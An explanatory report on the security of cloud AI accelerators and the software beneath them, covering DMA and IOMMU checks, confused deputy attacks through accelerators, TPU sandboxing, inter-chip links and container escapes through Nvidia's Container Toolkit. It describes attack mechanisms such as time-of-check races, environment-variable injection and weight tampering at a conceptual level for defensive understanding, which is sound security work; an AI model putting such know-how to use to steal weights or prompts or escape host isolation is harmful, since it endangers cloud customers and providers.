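# Security of custom AI chips and of the software beneath cloud AI services

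## The parts of a cloud AI service and who must be trusted

A cloud AI service runs an AI model in a company's data centers and returns the results to users over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, as do platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, which businesses use to build applications with models they do not host. The arithmetic takes place on accelerators, chips that multiply the large tables of numbers in a neural network much faster than an ordinary processor. Many of these are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the cloud company buys from Nvidia or AMD. Others are custom accelerators, which a cloud company designs, alone or with partners, for its own use. The main ones are Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia.

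A user's text passes through a good deal of software that users never see before it reaches the accelerator. A flaw in that software can expose what people typed, leak the model, change the answers or stop the service. Most published research on such flaws concerns Nvidia's GPUs, because anyone can buy one and study it. Custom accelerators mostly stay inside their owners' buildings, so outsiders know much less about them.

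### From the prompt to the chip and back

Google has published the first part of the route a prompt takes through Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs with extra privacy protection. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025), the user's device opens an encrypted connection to a frontend server and checks that the server is genuine and unmodified. The frontend then opens another encrypted channel to the services behind it, which communicate with the model servers. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the chip has to compute on unencrypted data, so something near the end of the route must decrypt it.

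On the model server, the serving software splits the prompt into tokens (fragments of words, which the model handles as numbers) and groups it with other users' prompts to keep the chip busy. Two open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, do this on both TPUs and GPUs. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reported that Amazon runs a private version of vLLM for Bedrock and that Anthropic has written its own engine for Trainium.

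The model then works in two phases, as *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the prefill phase it processes the whole prompt at once. In the decode phase it produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. To avoid repeating work, the serving software keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a store called the KV cache, which can fill tens of gigabytes of accelerator memory in a long conversation. This matters for security because the accelerator's memory holds both the weights and a detailed trace of the user's text while the model writes the answer.

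Developers write the model in a framework such as PyTorch. A compiler translates that code into instructions for the chip, and a runtime loads the instructions and supplies them with data. The compiler does more on a TPU than on a GPU. According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, a TPU has no GPU-style caches and no hardware that assigns work during execution, so the compiler decides in advance where every piece of data will be stored. Software also manages Maia 200's on-chip memory.

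The driver sits below the runtime and passes a program's requests to the accelerator. It runs on the host, which is the server the accelerators are attached to, with an ordinary processor and operating system. Part of the driver runs with full system privileges. If several customers share a host, a hypervisor divides it into virtual machines that behave like separate computers, and controls which of them can use which accelerator. The accelerator can use direct memory access (DMA) to fetch data from host memory without going through the processor. A unit called the IOMMU limits which addresses it can reach.

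Firmware is software stored on a device and run by the device itself. The accelerator's firmware starts it and sets it up before any customer's program is loaded. The server also contains a management controller, a small separate computer with its own firmware. Administrators use it to control the server remotely.

The next part is the chip. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) reports that Maia 200 has 272 megabytes of memory on the silicon and 216 gigabytes in stacks beside it in the same package. Large models do not fit on one chip, so the machine also includes links between chips. Four Maia chips connect directly, and Ethernet switches join up to 6,144. Amazon's newest system divides the work on a single prompt between two kinds of chip. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, a Trainium3 processes the prompt, a Trainium3SR generates the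 answer, and Amazon's network connects the two. The results of the first phase must therefore cross that network before the second can begin.

StorageReview reports that network cards on Google's TPU 8t read and write the accelerator's memory directly, whereas earlier generations copied everything through host memory first. This is faster, but it removes a point where host software could have inspected or blocked a transfer. The finished tokens travel back through the host and the serving software to the user.

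### The custom chips now in use

The newest TPU that customers can rent is Ironwood, the seventh generation. Google has announced four eighth-generation systems: the 8t for training, the 8i for inference (running a finished model), the 8i Max for very long inputs and the 8tx for confidential work. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four as "coming soon". Google trains and runs Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic plans to use up to one million of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*. Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google has nearly 100 TPU customers and that some can now install the chips in their own data centers.

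Amazon made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025, and AWS's *Trainium3 UltraServers Now Available* named Anthropic and Bedrock among the chip's users. Trainium3SR followed on December 1, 2026. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026).

Microsoft's current chip, Maia 200, runs Microsoft Copilot, OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own MAI models, and Maia 300 will enter production in 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*. Microsoft uses Maia mostly for its own services. Azure customers could not yet rent Maia chips as of May 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic in talks to use Microsoft's custom AI chip*.

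All three companies still use GPUs they buy from others. Nvidia hardware still handled most Copilot work in October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*, and Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that Amazon plans to install another two million Nvidia GPUs over two years. Dighe and Levin write that Maia 200 uses the same standardized racks and Azure management software as the GPUs Microsoft buys. A flaw in that software could affect both kinds of chip, so some of what researchers learn on GPU servers should also apply to custom chips, even where the chips themselves have little in common.

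Custom accelerators differ from Nvidia GPUs most clearly in who writes the lowest-level software. Nvidia writes the driver and firmware for its GPUs, so a cloud company that buys them depends on Nvidia for fixes. With a custom accelerator, the cloud company controls both the chip's design and the software that runs it. Microsoft, for example, distributes firmware for its Maia accelerator through Azure's own management system. This arrangement reduces the number of companies that must be trusted and lets the cloud company fix flaws without waiting for a supplier, but it also means fewer outsiders are able to find those flaws.

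A custom chip can include work from several companies. Patel and colleagues report that Amazon's chip subsidiary Annapurna designs the logic of Trainium3, the design firm Alchip does the physical layout and the package, and Synopsys supplies the circuits for the PCIe connections under license. Outsiders can read only part of the software for these chips. Google Cloud describes its TPU compiler as open source, whereas StorageReview writes that the compiler and runtime remain closed. Both may be right, since the general part of the compiler, XLA, is public, and Google has long shipped the TPU-specific part without source code. Amazon has begun to open its compilers and libraries, but this does not reveal the firmware beneath them.

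### Why the lowest layers matter most

The attack surface of a system is every point where an attacker can send input to it or read from it. A trust boundary is a line inside the system where data or commands pass between parts that do not fully trust each other, such as the line between a customer's virtual machine and the hypervisor. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security promise to hold. These parts are called "trusted" because the promise depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust.

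The trusted computing base depends on what the provider promises. If the provider promises that other customers cannot read a prompt, the base includes the serving software, the driver, the hypervisor, the firmware and the chip. If it also promises that its own administrators cannot read the prompt, the base must exclude the hypervisor and the host's operating system, because administrators control them.

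A lower layer can undo the protections above it because each layer relies on the one beneath to enforce its rules. For example, the serving software might keep each customer's KV cache in a separate region of memory and check that each request uses only the region belonging to its customer. It relies on the driver to map each region to the right place on the accelerator. The driver relies on the hypervisor to assign the right device, and all of them rely on the firmware to set up the chip's memory protection correctly. An attacker who controls the firmware may be able to read the memory directly, bypassing the serving software's checks even if they contain no mistakes.

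Such an attack is also hard to detect and remove. Monitoring tools read the accelerator's status through its driver and firmware, and altered firmware can report the expected values. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove the altered firmware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists a similar threat, in which a customer rents a whole server with no hypervisor, finds a vulnerable device in it, hides there and attacks the next customer to rent the machine.

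A model spread over many chips leaves only part of its weights on each, so an attacker who controls one accelerator does not get the whole model. Designers can also remove a layer, such as the hypervisor, from the trusted computing base by using a trusted execution environment, an area that hardware isolates and usually encrypts. A hostile hypervisor can then switch off a virtual machine but cannot read it. Some other part must hold the keys. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that in Google's TPU 8tx this protection starts from an AMD host processor. A customer who wants to keep prompts secret from Google's administrators therefore has to trust AMD's processor and its security firmware as well as Google's chip. The customer can check part of this through attestation, a signed statement by hardware of which firmware and software it is running. The value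 of attestation depends on a root of trust, the piece of hardware that everyone has to assume is correct.

### What attackers want and where they start

A cloud AI service may need to keep both prompts and model weights secret. Prompts and answers can contain medical records, business plans or source code. Private AI Compute discards them when the session ends, so someone who breaks in later cannot read them. Weights are valuable because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The weights of an open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo are not secret, since anyone can download them, but its users' prompts need the same protection.

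Attackers may instead want to change the outputs, by altering the weights or disturbing the calculation. Noor and colleagues describe hardware faults and silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no error message, as unavoidable in large clusters. Tampering could be mistaken for an ordinary fault. Finally, attackers may want to make the service unavailable. Google Cloud's Titanium document describes an insider who installs defective firmware that makes motherboards permanently unusable.

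Four kinds of attacker recur in the research. The first is another tenant, a customer who wants someone else's data and whose work runs on the same hardware at the same time or later. This attacker may not need to break anything. Noor and colleagues warn that sharing memory and KV caches between customers can leak prompts through side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing.

A customer may also attack the provider itself, to take over the host or steal the weights of a model that the provider runs. The customer's access depends on what the provider rents out. A person who types into Copilot supplies only text, which the serving software processes first. A company that rents TPUs or Trainium chips supplies whole programs, which interact with the compiler, the runtime and usually the driver. Interfaces that give customers lower-level access improve performance but also enlarge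 the attack surface. Anthropic, for example, writes all its own kernels for Trainium, which are the small programs that run on the accelerator itself.

Insiders at the provider already have credentials. They may be able to log in to hosts, change network equipment or send out an old firmware version with a known flaw. Google's defenses include requiring several people to approve administrative actions and, in Private AI Compute, giving nobody command-line access to the TPU machines. According to Google Cloud, outside attackers commonly start by taking over the account of an employee or contractor, which gives them an insider's access.

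Someone with physical access can steal a drive, attach a malicious device or a debugging tool, tap a cable, or freeze a memory module and read it elsewhere. An accelerator's main memory is harder to remove than the host's because it sits in the same package as the chip. The links between chips are more exposed than that memory. Google's stated principle is to distrust every connector, circuit board and cable outside the chip package. Dighe and Levin describe the speed, routing and flow control of Maia's links in detail but do not mention encryption, so it is unclear whether Microsoft encrypts that traffic.

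| Attacker | What the attacker has at the start | Where the attack starts |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | An account, or a rented share of the same hardware | Serving software; the chip's shared memory and links |
| A customer attacking the provider | The right to send prompts or run programs | Serving software, compiler, runtime or driver; firmware if the customer rents a whole server |
| An insider at the provider | Staff credentials | Host operating system, hypervisor, firmware updates, network equipment |
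| Someone with physical access | The machine itself, in the data center or during delivery | Memory modules, connectors, debug ports, cables, firmware |

The rows can overlap. Google now lets some customers keep TPUs in their own data centers, where a customer can also be the person with physical access and Google's guards and metal detectors no longer protect the chips.

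## How accelerators reach memory, and who checks the address

An operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory by controlling what the processor can access while each program runs. An accelerator bypasses this control by using direct memory access (DMA) to read inputs from memory and write results back. The *VFIO* page of the Linux kernel documentation describes DMA as by far the most critical part of a device's interface for security, because a device that can read and write system memory can endanger the whole system. Something other than the processor therefore has to check the addresses an accelerator uses.

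### From a buffer to a DMA transfer

Danduri's slides *Speed Kills* follow a program that recognizes objects in photographs as it runs on a small accelerator from the chipmaker NXP. The main steps are similar on data-center accelerators, though the details differ.

The program first puts the photograph in a buffer, a stretch of memory it has reserved. The photograph is 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 bytes. The program addresses the buffer as one continuous block, but the operating system divides physical memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the 37 pages that hold the photograph can lie anywhere. A page table maps each address the program uses to a physical page. Each program has its own page table, so when it runs on the processor, none of its addresses lead to another program's private pages.

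Next, the program calls the driver through an ioctl, a system call for device-specific commands. The driver finds the physical pages behind the buffer and makes them available for DMA. On the NXP chip, the accelerator has its own page table. The driver creates this table at startup, writes its location into the accelerator's registers, and adds pages to it as programs request them.

The program's runtime then writes a command buffer, a list of operations with the addresses of the inputs and output. A second ioctl puts this list in the accelerator's queue. Some devices let a program add work to the queue directly and then notify the device by writing to a register called a doorbell. This saves the time of a call into the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, but the kernel no longer handles each command.

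Finally, the accelerator reads the commands, fetches the photograph by DMA, runs the model and writes 1,001 scores to the output buffer. A data-center accelerator usually copies weights and prompts into its own memory first, and later commands refer to addresses there.

The program supplies the addresses in the command buffer. If nothing checks them against the pages that the driver approved for that program, addresses outside those pages will also work.

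### What the IOMMU checks

The IOMMU sits between devices and host memory. When a device makes a DMA request, the IOMMU looks up the address in a table that the operating system set up for that device. It then either translates the address and lets the request through, or blocks the request. Engineers first built IOMMUs to translate addresses for devices that could reach only a limited range of them, and added isolation later.

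Suppose two programs, A and B, share one accelerator. Page 1 belongs to A, page 2 belongs to B, and page 3 belongs to the operating system. Both programs have work in progress, so the driver has opened pages 1 and 2 to the accelerator and left page 3 closed. The outcome of a command depends on how the machine organizes its tables:

| Command | Should it work? | No IOMMU | One table for the device | One table per program |
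|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads page 1 | Yes | Works | Works | Works |
| B reads page 2 | Yes | Works | Works | Works |
| A reads page 2 | No | Works | Works | Blocked |
| A reads page 3 | No | Works | Blocked | Blocked |

With one table for the whole device, the IOMMU protects the operating system but not B. The request "accelerator reads page 2" looks the same whether A or B asked for it, and the accelerator is allowed to read page 2.

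Hardware can supply the missing information. PCIe, the standard connection between a server and its devices, defines a tag called a PASID (process address space ID). Yu, an Intel engineer, describes a processor register that holds the current program's tag and an instruction that submits work to a device with the tag attached. The IOMMU then uses the device and tag together to select a table, as the KVM Forum slides *Scalable Work Submission In Device Virtualization* show. The same mechanism lets a device use a program's own addresses, which requires an IOMMU, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Shared Virtual Addressing (SVA) with ENQCMD*. However, if a flaw in the accelerator attaches B's tag to A's request, A can read page 2 again.

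An IOMMU also controls access in whole pages. The photograph fills 36 pages and three quarters of another, which leaves 1,024 bytes that the accelerator can reach but doesn't need. If the operating system stores something else there, the accelerator can read that too. Thunderclap (2019), by Markettos, Watson and colleagues, demonstrated leaks of this kind with malicious devices. *WADJET* (2026), which proposes a way to authorize whole jobs on reprogrammable chips, cites it as background. Researchers have also got past a working IOMMU by flipping bits in a GPU's memory. Linux also has a setting, with "unsafe" in its name, that lets an administrator use devices without IOMMU protection.

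### The confused deputy

Program A's trick is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program that lacks a permission gets a more privileged program to act for it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

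In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, but could not specify which it was using for each file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favor capabilities, which are references that identify an object and grant the right to use it. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

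An accelerator is in the same position as the compiler. It has broad access to memory and takes addresses from programs that have much less access. An address, like a file name, identifies something but doesn't prove that the program supplying it has a right to use it.

One remedy is for the driver to check every command before the accelerator receives it. The driver for VideoCore 4, the graphics chip in early Raspberry Pi computers, has to do this because the chip has no IOMMU. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/vc4 Broadcom VC4 Graphics Driver*, programs refer to buffers rather than physical addresses. The driver checks that every access stays inside the job's buffers, fills in the real addresses, and writes the result to separate memory for the chip to read. This comes close to Hardy's capabilities. But the documentation describes checking as hard to get right and says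 it takes a lot of processor time. For one type of command list, the kernel writes the list itself instead of checking the program's version.

A flaw from August 2026 shows one way such checks fail. The VideoCore driver inspects each shader, a small program for the graphics chip, only once and then relies on it not changing. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68445 kernel* (2026) describes how a program could gain write access to a shader after the inspection. The check was sound, but the chip could then run code that the driver had never checked. Red Hat rated the flaw medium severity, and the fix keeps checked shaders read-only.

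### Six of seven accelerators

*Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026), the paper behind Danduri's slides, is the first in-depth study of confused deputy attacks through AI accelerators. It covers edge accelerators, which run models on devices such as cameras, cars and appliances rather than in a data center. Vendors document these chips poorly, so Danduri and Machiry built a tool called DeputyHunt to work out how each one handles memory. The tool examines code both without running it (static analysis) and as it runs (dynamic analysis), and uses a large language model to help extract the relevant details.

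Danduri and Machiry applied it to seven accelerators, one each from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. The attack was feasible on six. They estimate that this affects more than 128 systems-on-chip (single chips that combine a processor with other components) and more than 100 million devices.

According to the slides, the cause on the NXP chip is that all programs share the accelerator's one page table (the "one table for the device" column above), and the accelerator has no record of which program issued which command. The vendor also mapped entire regions of memory in advance so that programs could communicate with the accelerator without going through the kernel each time. This saved time but let the accelerator reach more memory. Danduri notes that even if a vendor protects the kernel's memory, programs can still reach each other's data through the accelerator.

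The attacker has to control a program that uses the accelerator. This can be a malicious app, or a legitimate one with a memory error that lets the attacker overwrite as little as four bytes. An ordinary program can then read or change memory that the operating system does not allow it to access.

The paper's abstract does not identify the accelerator that resisted or give the reason. Given the mechanism, that accelerator probably has either a separate table for each program or a driver that checks commands. The vendors acknowledged the findings (CVE-2025-66425), but this does not show which of them have changed their products.

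Danduri's slides propose two fixes. The kernel driver could check command buffers before submitting them, but vendors might then have to publish the code that builds those buffers, which they keep closed. Alternatively, the accelerator's firmware could have the processor confirm each memory region before using it. The paper develops a defense that validates accesses on demand, and measures a slowdown of about 15 percent in a simulator, which Danduri and Machiry call minimal. A cloud company that has spent billions on accelerators might disagree, although a simulation of small chips is a weak guide to the slowdown on large ones.

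### How programs reach a TPU

Google has changed how programs reach its cloud TPUs, and the change affects who checks the address. Up to TPU v4, a program opens a device file whose name begins with /dev/accel. From v5 on, it uses /dev/vfio. *TPU Support* documents both arrangements for gVisor, Google's open-source sandbox for running untrusted programs. gVisor's *package tpuproxy* (2025) accordingly contains one proxy for VFIO and another for devices based on Gasket, a Google driver framework.

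VFIO, a general part of Linux, gives a program or virtual machine direct control of a device. The program asks the kernel to make some of its own memory available to the device, and the kernel sets up the IOMMU to allow that access. The device can then reach only memory the program could already use, so the program gains nothing by giving it a false address. This solves the confused deputy problem as long as everything that uses the device belongs to one party. It also replaces much of a vendor's privileged driver with shared Linux code that many more people have examined.

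VFIO is less suited to devices that several programs share. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025), a meeting of Linux developers, show that safe sharing is still being designed. In one proposal, a small policy program in the kernel would approve or refuse each request to map memory, based partly on which process made it. The hardware must also place each program's registers at least a page apart, which on some systems means 64 kilobytes, because the kernel can expose a device's registers only in whole pages.

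gVisor adds less protection for TPUs than for ordinary software. Normally it handles a program's system calls itself, and filters limit the calls that the sandbox can make to the host's kernel. For TPUs, it copies each ioctl's parameters and forwards the request to the host's driver. The filters check that the type of request is on an approved list. gVisor does not validate DMA buffers, and it adds no hardware isolation beyond what the host has set up. If the TPU driver has a flaw in an approved request, a program in the sandbox can reach it.

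The sandbox is still useful because TPU programs contain a lot of other code. gVisor continues to block many attacks on the Linux kernel, including one that used the kernel flaw CVE-2022-0185. According to gVisor's documentation, VFIO could in theory isolate memory through the host's IOMMU on TPU v5 and later, but the application would have to set this up because gVisor does not.

Google Cloud's *Use a custom OS image* describes the settings inside a customer's virtual machine. TPU v5p, v6e and TPU7x (Ironwood) all use VFIO. The instructions require customers to turn on the Intel IOMMU for v5p and TPU7x. They don't list v6e, but it may still use an IOMMU, because the setting applies only to Intel processors. The same setting turns on the IOMMU's scalable mode, which supports PASID tags, but TPUs don't necessarily use them.

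Other settings are more permissive. The instructions give every user of the virtual machine read and write access to the TPU. On x86 machines, they also configure VFIO to accept a system that can't filter interrupts, the signals a device uses to get the processor's attention. These choices are reasonable if the customer trusts everything in the virtual machine. They affect isolation among that customer's own programs, while the hypervisor and the physical host's IOMMU must keep customers apart.

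### Whether the finding carries over to data centers

The attack in *Speed Kills* depends on several conditions, and cloud accelerators meet only some of them, so the paper does not show that one cloud customer can read another's data.

The attacker must be able to send commands to the accelerator. Companies that rent the chips can do this, but chatbot users cannot unless they first take over the serving software.

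The accelerator must also be able to reach valuable memory. An edge accelerator typically shares main memory with the processor, so a false address can point directly into kernel memory. A data-center accelerator has its own memory and reaches the host's over PCIe, where an IOMMU can block access to a false address. However, the host's IOMMU does not check the chip's reads of its own memory, which holds the weights and the KV cache. Separation there depends on hardware inside the chip and on the firmware that configures it. Outsiders know little about either on custom accelerators.

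The largest difference is that programs from different developers often share an accelerator on an edge device, while cloud companies usually assign a whole accelerator to one customer's virtual machine. A single table for the device then covers only that customer, so a program that reads page 2 finds only more of the same customer's data. The attack matters again if the customer runs other people's code, for example by letting users upload programs and running them in containers on a rented TPU. Such a customer can't rely on gVisor to check DMA buffers, and Google's instructions leave the device open to every user of the virtual machine.

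The attack also requires that the commands go unchecked. AWS says its driver controls the DMA engines on its accelerators, so the kernel could check addresses there, though this doesn't prove that it checks them all. With VFIO, a TPU program can drive the device directly, so protection depends on the IOMMU instead. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *QAIC driver*, Qualcomm's accelerator driver is "not aware of the resources" that programs load, because most of that activity takes place inside commands that the driver passes on. When a program crashes, the driver has to signal software on the device to release whatever that program was using.

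The list of vendors is some reason for concern. Google, Nvidia and AWS all supply cloud accelerators, and because only one of the seven products resisted, at least two of these three companies had a vulnerable product. The AWS product may be a cloud chip, since AWS's Inferentia and Trainium run in Amazon's data centers, but the abstract does not name the model, and it could also be the one that resisted.

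The study is good evidence that accelerator designers have given up address checks for speed. For cloud services, the risk it describes is mainly between programs inside one customer's machine. The danger to other customers would grow if providers began to share single accelerators among customers without giving each customer a separate table.

### Links between chips

Large models run on many accelerators, which read and write each other's memory. When one chip requests an address in another's memory, something must also decide whether the request is legitimate.

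The host's IOMMU often cannot check the address when one accelerator accesses another's memory over a direct link, because the request never passes through it. The Linux kernel documentation describes the same problem for ordinary PCIe devices. Two functions of one device may communicate internally, and some bridges redirect traffic between devices before it reaches the IOMMU. Linux therefore sorts devices into IOMMU groups, the smallest sets it can isolate from everything else, and gives each group a single owner. The same reasoning suggests that accelerators joined by unchecked links should all be assigned to one customer, even if they span many servers.

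Software that the customer runs can help operate these links. Under Google Cloud's instructions, the network between TPUs requires a program called the vBar agent, which runs in a container with full privileges inside the virtual machine. An attacker who took over the agent would probably control that virtual machine. Whether they could also reach chips outside the customer's allocation depends on checks in the network and in the neighboring chips, which the instructions do not cover. gVisor avoids part of the problem by supporting only TPU configurations that fit in one virtual machine.

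Network cards can also reach accelerator memory. In May 2023, AWS added support to its accelerator driver for dma_buf, a Linux mechanism for sharing buffers between devices, because future versions of the software for Amazon's network adapter would need it. TPU 8t's network cards also access accelerator memory directly. In both designs, the driver sets up the sharing in advance, and data can then move without going through the processor. If the network port is on the accelerator itself, data from another machine can arrive without crossing the host's PCIe connection, so the receiving chip has to check the address. An attacker who controls the network hardware can do serious damage. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated this by changing a model's weights through a network processor.

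Encryption stops someone who taps a cable or controls a switch from reading the traffic, which can include the KV cache. If it also authenticates messages, the receiver can detect changes made in transit. Encryption does not stop an authorized chip from requesting an address it should not access, so a secure link needs address checks as well.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable attackers, calls for encrypted traffic between accelerators and for accelerators that can refuse the host access to their memory whatever the host's software does. It reports that current commercial accelerators do not meet its full set of requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for example, rely on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor for memory isolation. A research design called Ascend-CC (2024) lets the accelerator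 decide whether the host can access its memory, and removes the host's processor from the trusted computing base. For TPU, Trainium and Maia, it is unclear whether the links between chips encrypt their traffic or how the chips check requests from their neighbors. The standard notes that hardware protections take years to develop and that buyers have to ask for them while the vendor is still designing the chip, so customers can't easily add these features afterwards.

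Even encrypted links can leak information through timing. When two programs share a link, heavy traffic from one slows the other. The slowed program can measure the delay and infer what the other is doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) cites two studies of covert and side channels on links between GPUs, *NVBleed* and *Beyond the Bridge*. Custom accelerators could have the same weakness wherever different customers' traffic shares a link, because it comes from competition for capacity rather than from an error in Nvidia's design. Giving each customer separate links removes this signal but leaves capacity idle that other customers could have used.

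## Drivers, containers and monitoring tools on the host

An IOMMU checks memory addresses against tables that the host's software writes. An attacker who takes over that software can rewrite the tables, so the checks are only as reliable as the host. Accelerators make the host harder to defend because they need large drivers with full system privileges, and because the containers that AI software usually runs in need access to the device.

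### What an accelerator adds to the host

An accelerator's driver manages memory, DMA and queues of work, often for many programs at once, and must track which program owns what. Programs send it requests called ioctls, each of which can carry sizes, addresses and references to earlier requests. The driver has to check all of them, including combinations no normal program would send. Much of this code runs in the kernel, where one missed check can give an ordinary program control of the machine.

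A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel restricts to their own files, their own list of processes and a limited amount of memory. All the containers on a host share its kernel, whereas each virtual machine has its own.

An attacker who exploits a kernel or driver flaw from inside a container can take over the host and every other container on it. If the attacker is instead inside a virtual machine with its own accelerator and driver, the same flaw gives control of only that virtual machine. Going further requires another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in a service outside the virtual machine. Containers are still popular because they start quickly and many fit on one server.

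A container can't normally access an accelerator. Software on the host has to make the device available to it, along with libraries that match the host's driver. On Nvidia machines, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this. It runs with root (administrator) privileges and works on files the customer supplied while the container is still starting, before some of the container's restrictions are in force.

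Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz first wanted to know whether customers who share a GPU could read each other's models and prompts through the chip. Wiz writes that they switched to studying the toolkit when they saw how many ways there might be to escape a container through it.

### Two escapes through Nvidia's Container Toolkit

Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132 to Nvidia on September 1, 2024. Some container images (the packages of files from which containers start) include their own copies of Nvidia's libraries, so that software built for one version of the driver works with another. The toolkit located these files, checked that they were inside the container, and later made them available to the container's programs one by one, without checking whether anything had changed in the meantime. Wiz showed that a malicious image could change the files after the check, and the toolkit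 then opened the host's entire file system to the container. The driver for the Raspberry Pi's graphics chip had a very similar flaw, because it inspected a shader once and did not check for later changes.

At first the attacker could only read the host's files, but those files included the channel through which the host's container software receives commands. The channel still accepted commands, so the attacker could use it to start a new container with full privileges and take over the host.

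The attack requires control of an image that the host runs. Every customer has that control on a service that runs customers' own images. Elsewhere, an attacker must trick someone into running a malicious image or tamper with one in a trusted repository. The host need not be reachable from the internet. Wiz found that the attack worked at several cloud providers, and at some of them it could take over a whole cluster that customers shared through Kubernetes, which distributes containers across many servers. The flaw also exposed host files under gVisor, Google's sandbox, although the last step to full control failed without changes on some versions of Linux.

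Nvidia's September 26 patch was incomplete, so companies that installed it were still vulnerable. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that its researchers examined the patch in October and found that a container could still exploit the gap between check and use. According to Wiz, Nvidia's security team also noticed the problem. Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359, by default, but an administrator who turns on one optional feature reopens it.

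The other flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. While a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with root privileges. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this helper inherited environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start, from the customer's image. Some of these variables control which code a program loads, so a customer could make the helper load the customer's own code. This is another confused deputy, because the helper used the host's authority to follow the customer's instructions. Three lines were enough to define the malicious image.

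An attacker again needed control of a container image, and could use it to gain root access to the host. On a shared machine, that includes access to other customers' data and models. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and Nvidia published it in July with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw the week Nvidia published it, according to CISA's assessment in MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-23266*.

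Both flaws were in code that reconciles a container's version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, with the driver on the host. They also show how hard it is to avoid such flaws through configuration. Machines that used the Container Device Interface, a newer standard for giving containers access to devices, were immune to the 2024 flaw, but in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 they were the only ones exposed to the 2025 flaw.

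TPU, Trainium and Maia do not need Nvidia's toolkit, so these flaws don't affect them. Containers that use those chips still need access to the device, and the software that provides it has to handle a customer's container while running with more privileges than the customer has. Wiz's work doesn't show whether Google, Amazon and Microsoft have done this more carefully than Nvidia.

### Nvidia's driver flaws in 2026

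Nvidia's bulletins list the flaws it has fixed and give a rough picture of what goes wrong in a large accelerator driver. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that the May 2026 bulletin covered 14 flaws and credited researchers from Seoul National University and the security firm Binarly, among others. *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-289* (2026), a June advisory from Amazon Linux, gives Nvidia's descriptions of 11 driver flaws, four of which might let an attacker gain higher privileges and run code. Most of the others can crash the system or leak data.

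| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | The driver releases a piece of memory but keeps using it, when something else may already occupy it | CVE-2026-24187, rated 8.8 |
| Faulty number conversion | A number changes value when the driver converts it to another format, and the driver then writes past the end of a buffer | CVE-2026-24192 |
| Out-of-bounds read | The driver reads past the end of a buffer and may reveal what is there | CVE-2026-24196 |
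| Wrong permissions | The driver allows improper access to GPU resources | CVE-2026-24190 |
| Race condition | Operations overlap in an order the driver does not handle | CVE-2026-24198, which can leak memory |
| Unsafe default | The driver starts with an insecure setting | CVE-2026-24197, which can corrupt data when a GPU's partitions change |

Most of these are well-known errors in languages such as C, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and have little to do with AI. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* classifies the worst of them as a local attack, meaning that the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. This requirement is a real obstacle on an office computer, but every customer on a rented GPU server can already run programs there.

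Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in its next large bulletin, on September 30. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 of them were in the display driver, 63 rated high and 35 medium. Despite its name, the display driver also runs data-center GPUs. Most of the errors were of the kinds in the table, and some were in firmware. The other 16 flaws were in vGPU, Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among virtual machines.

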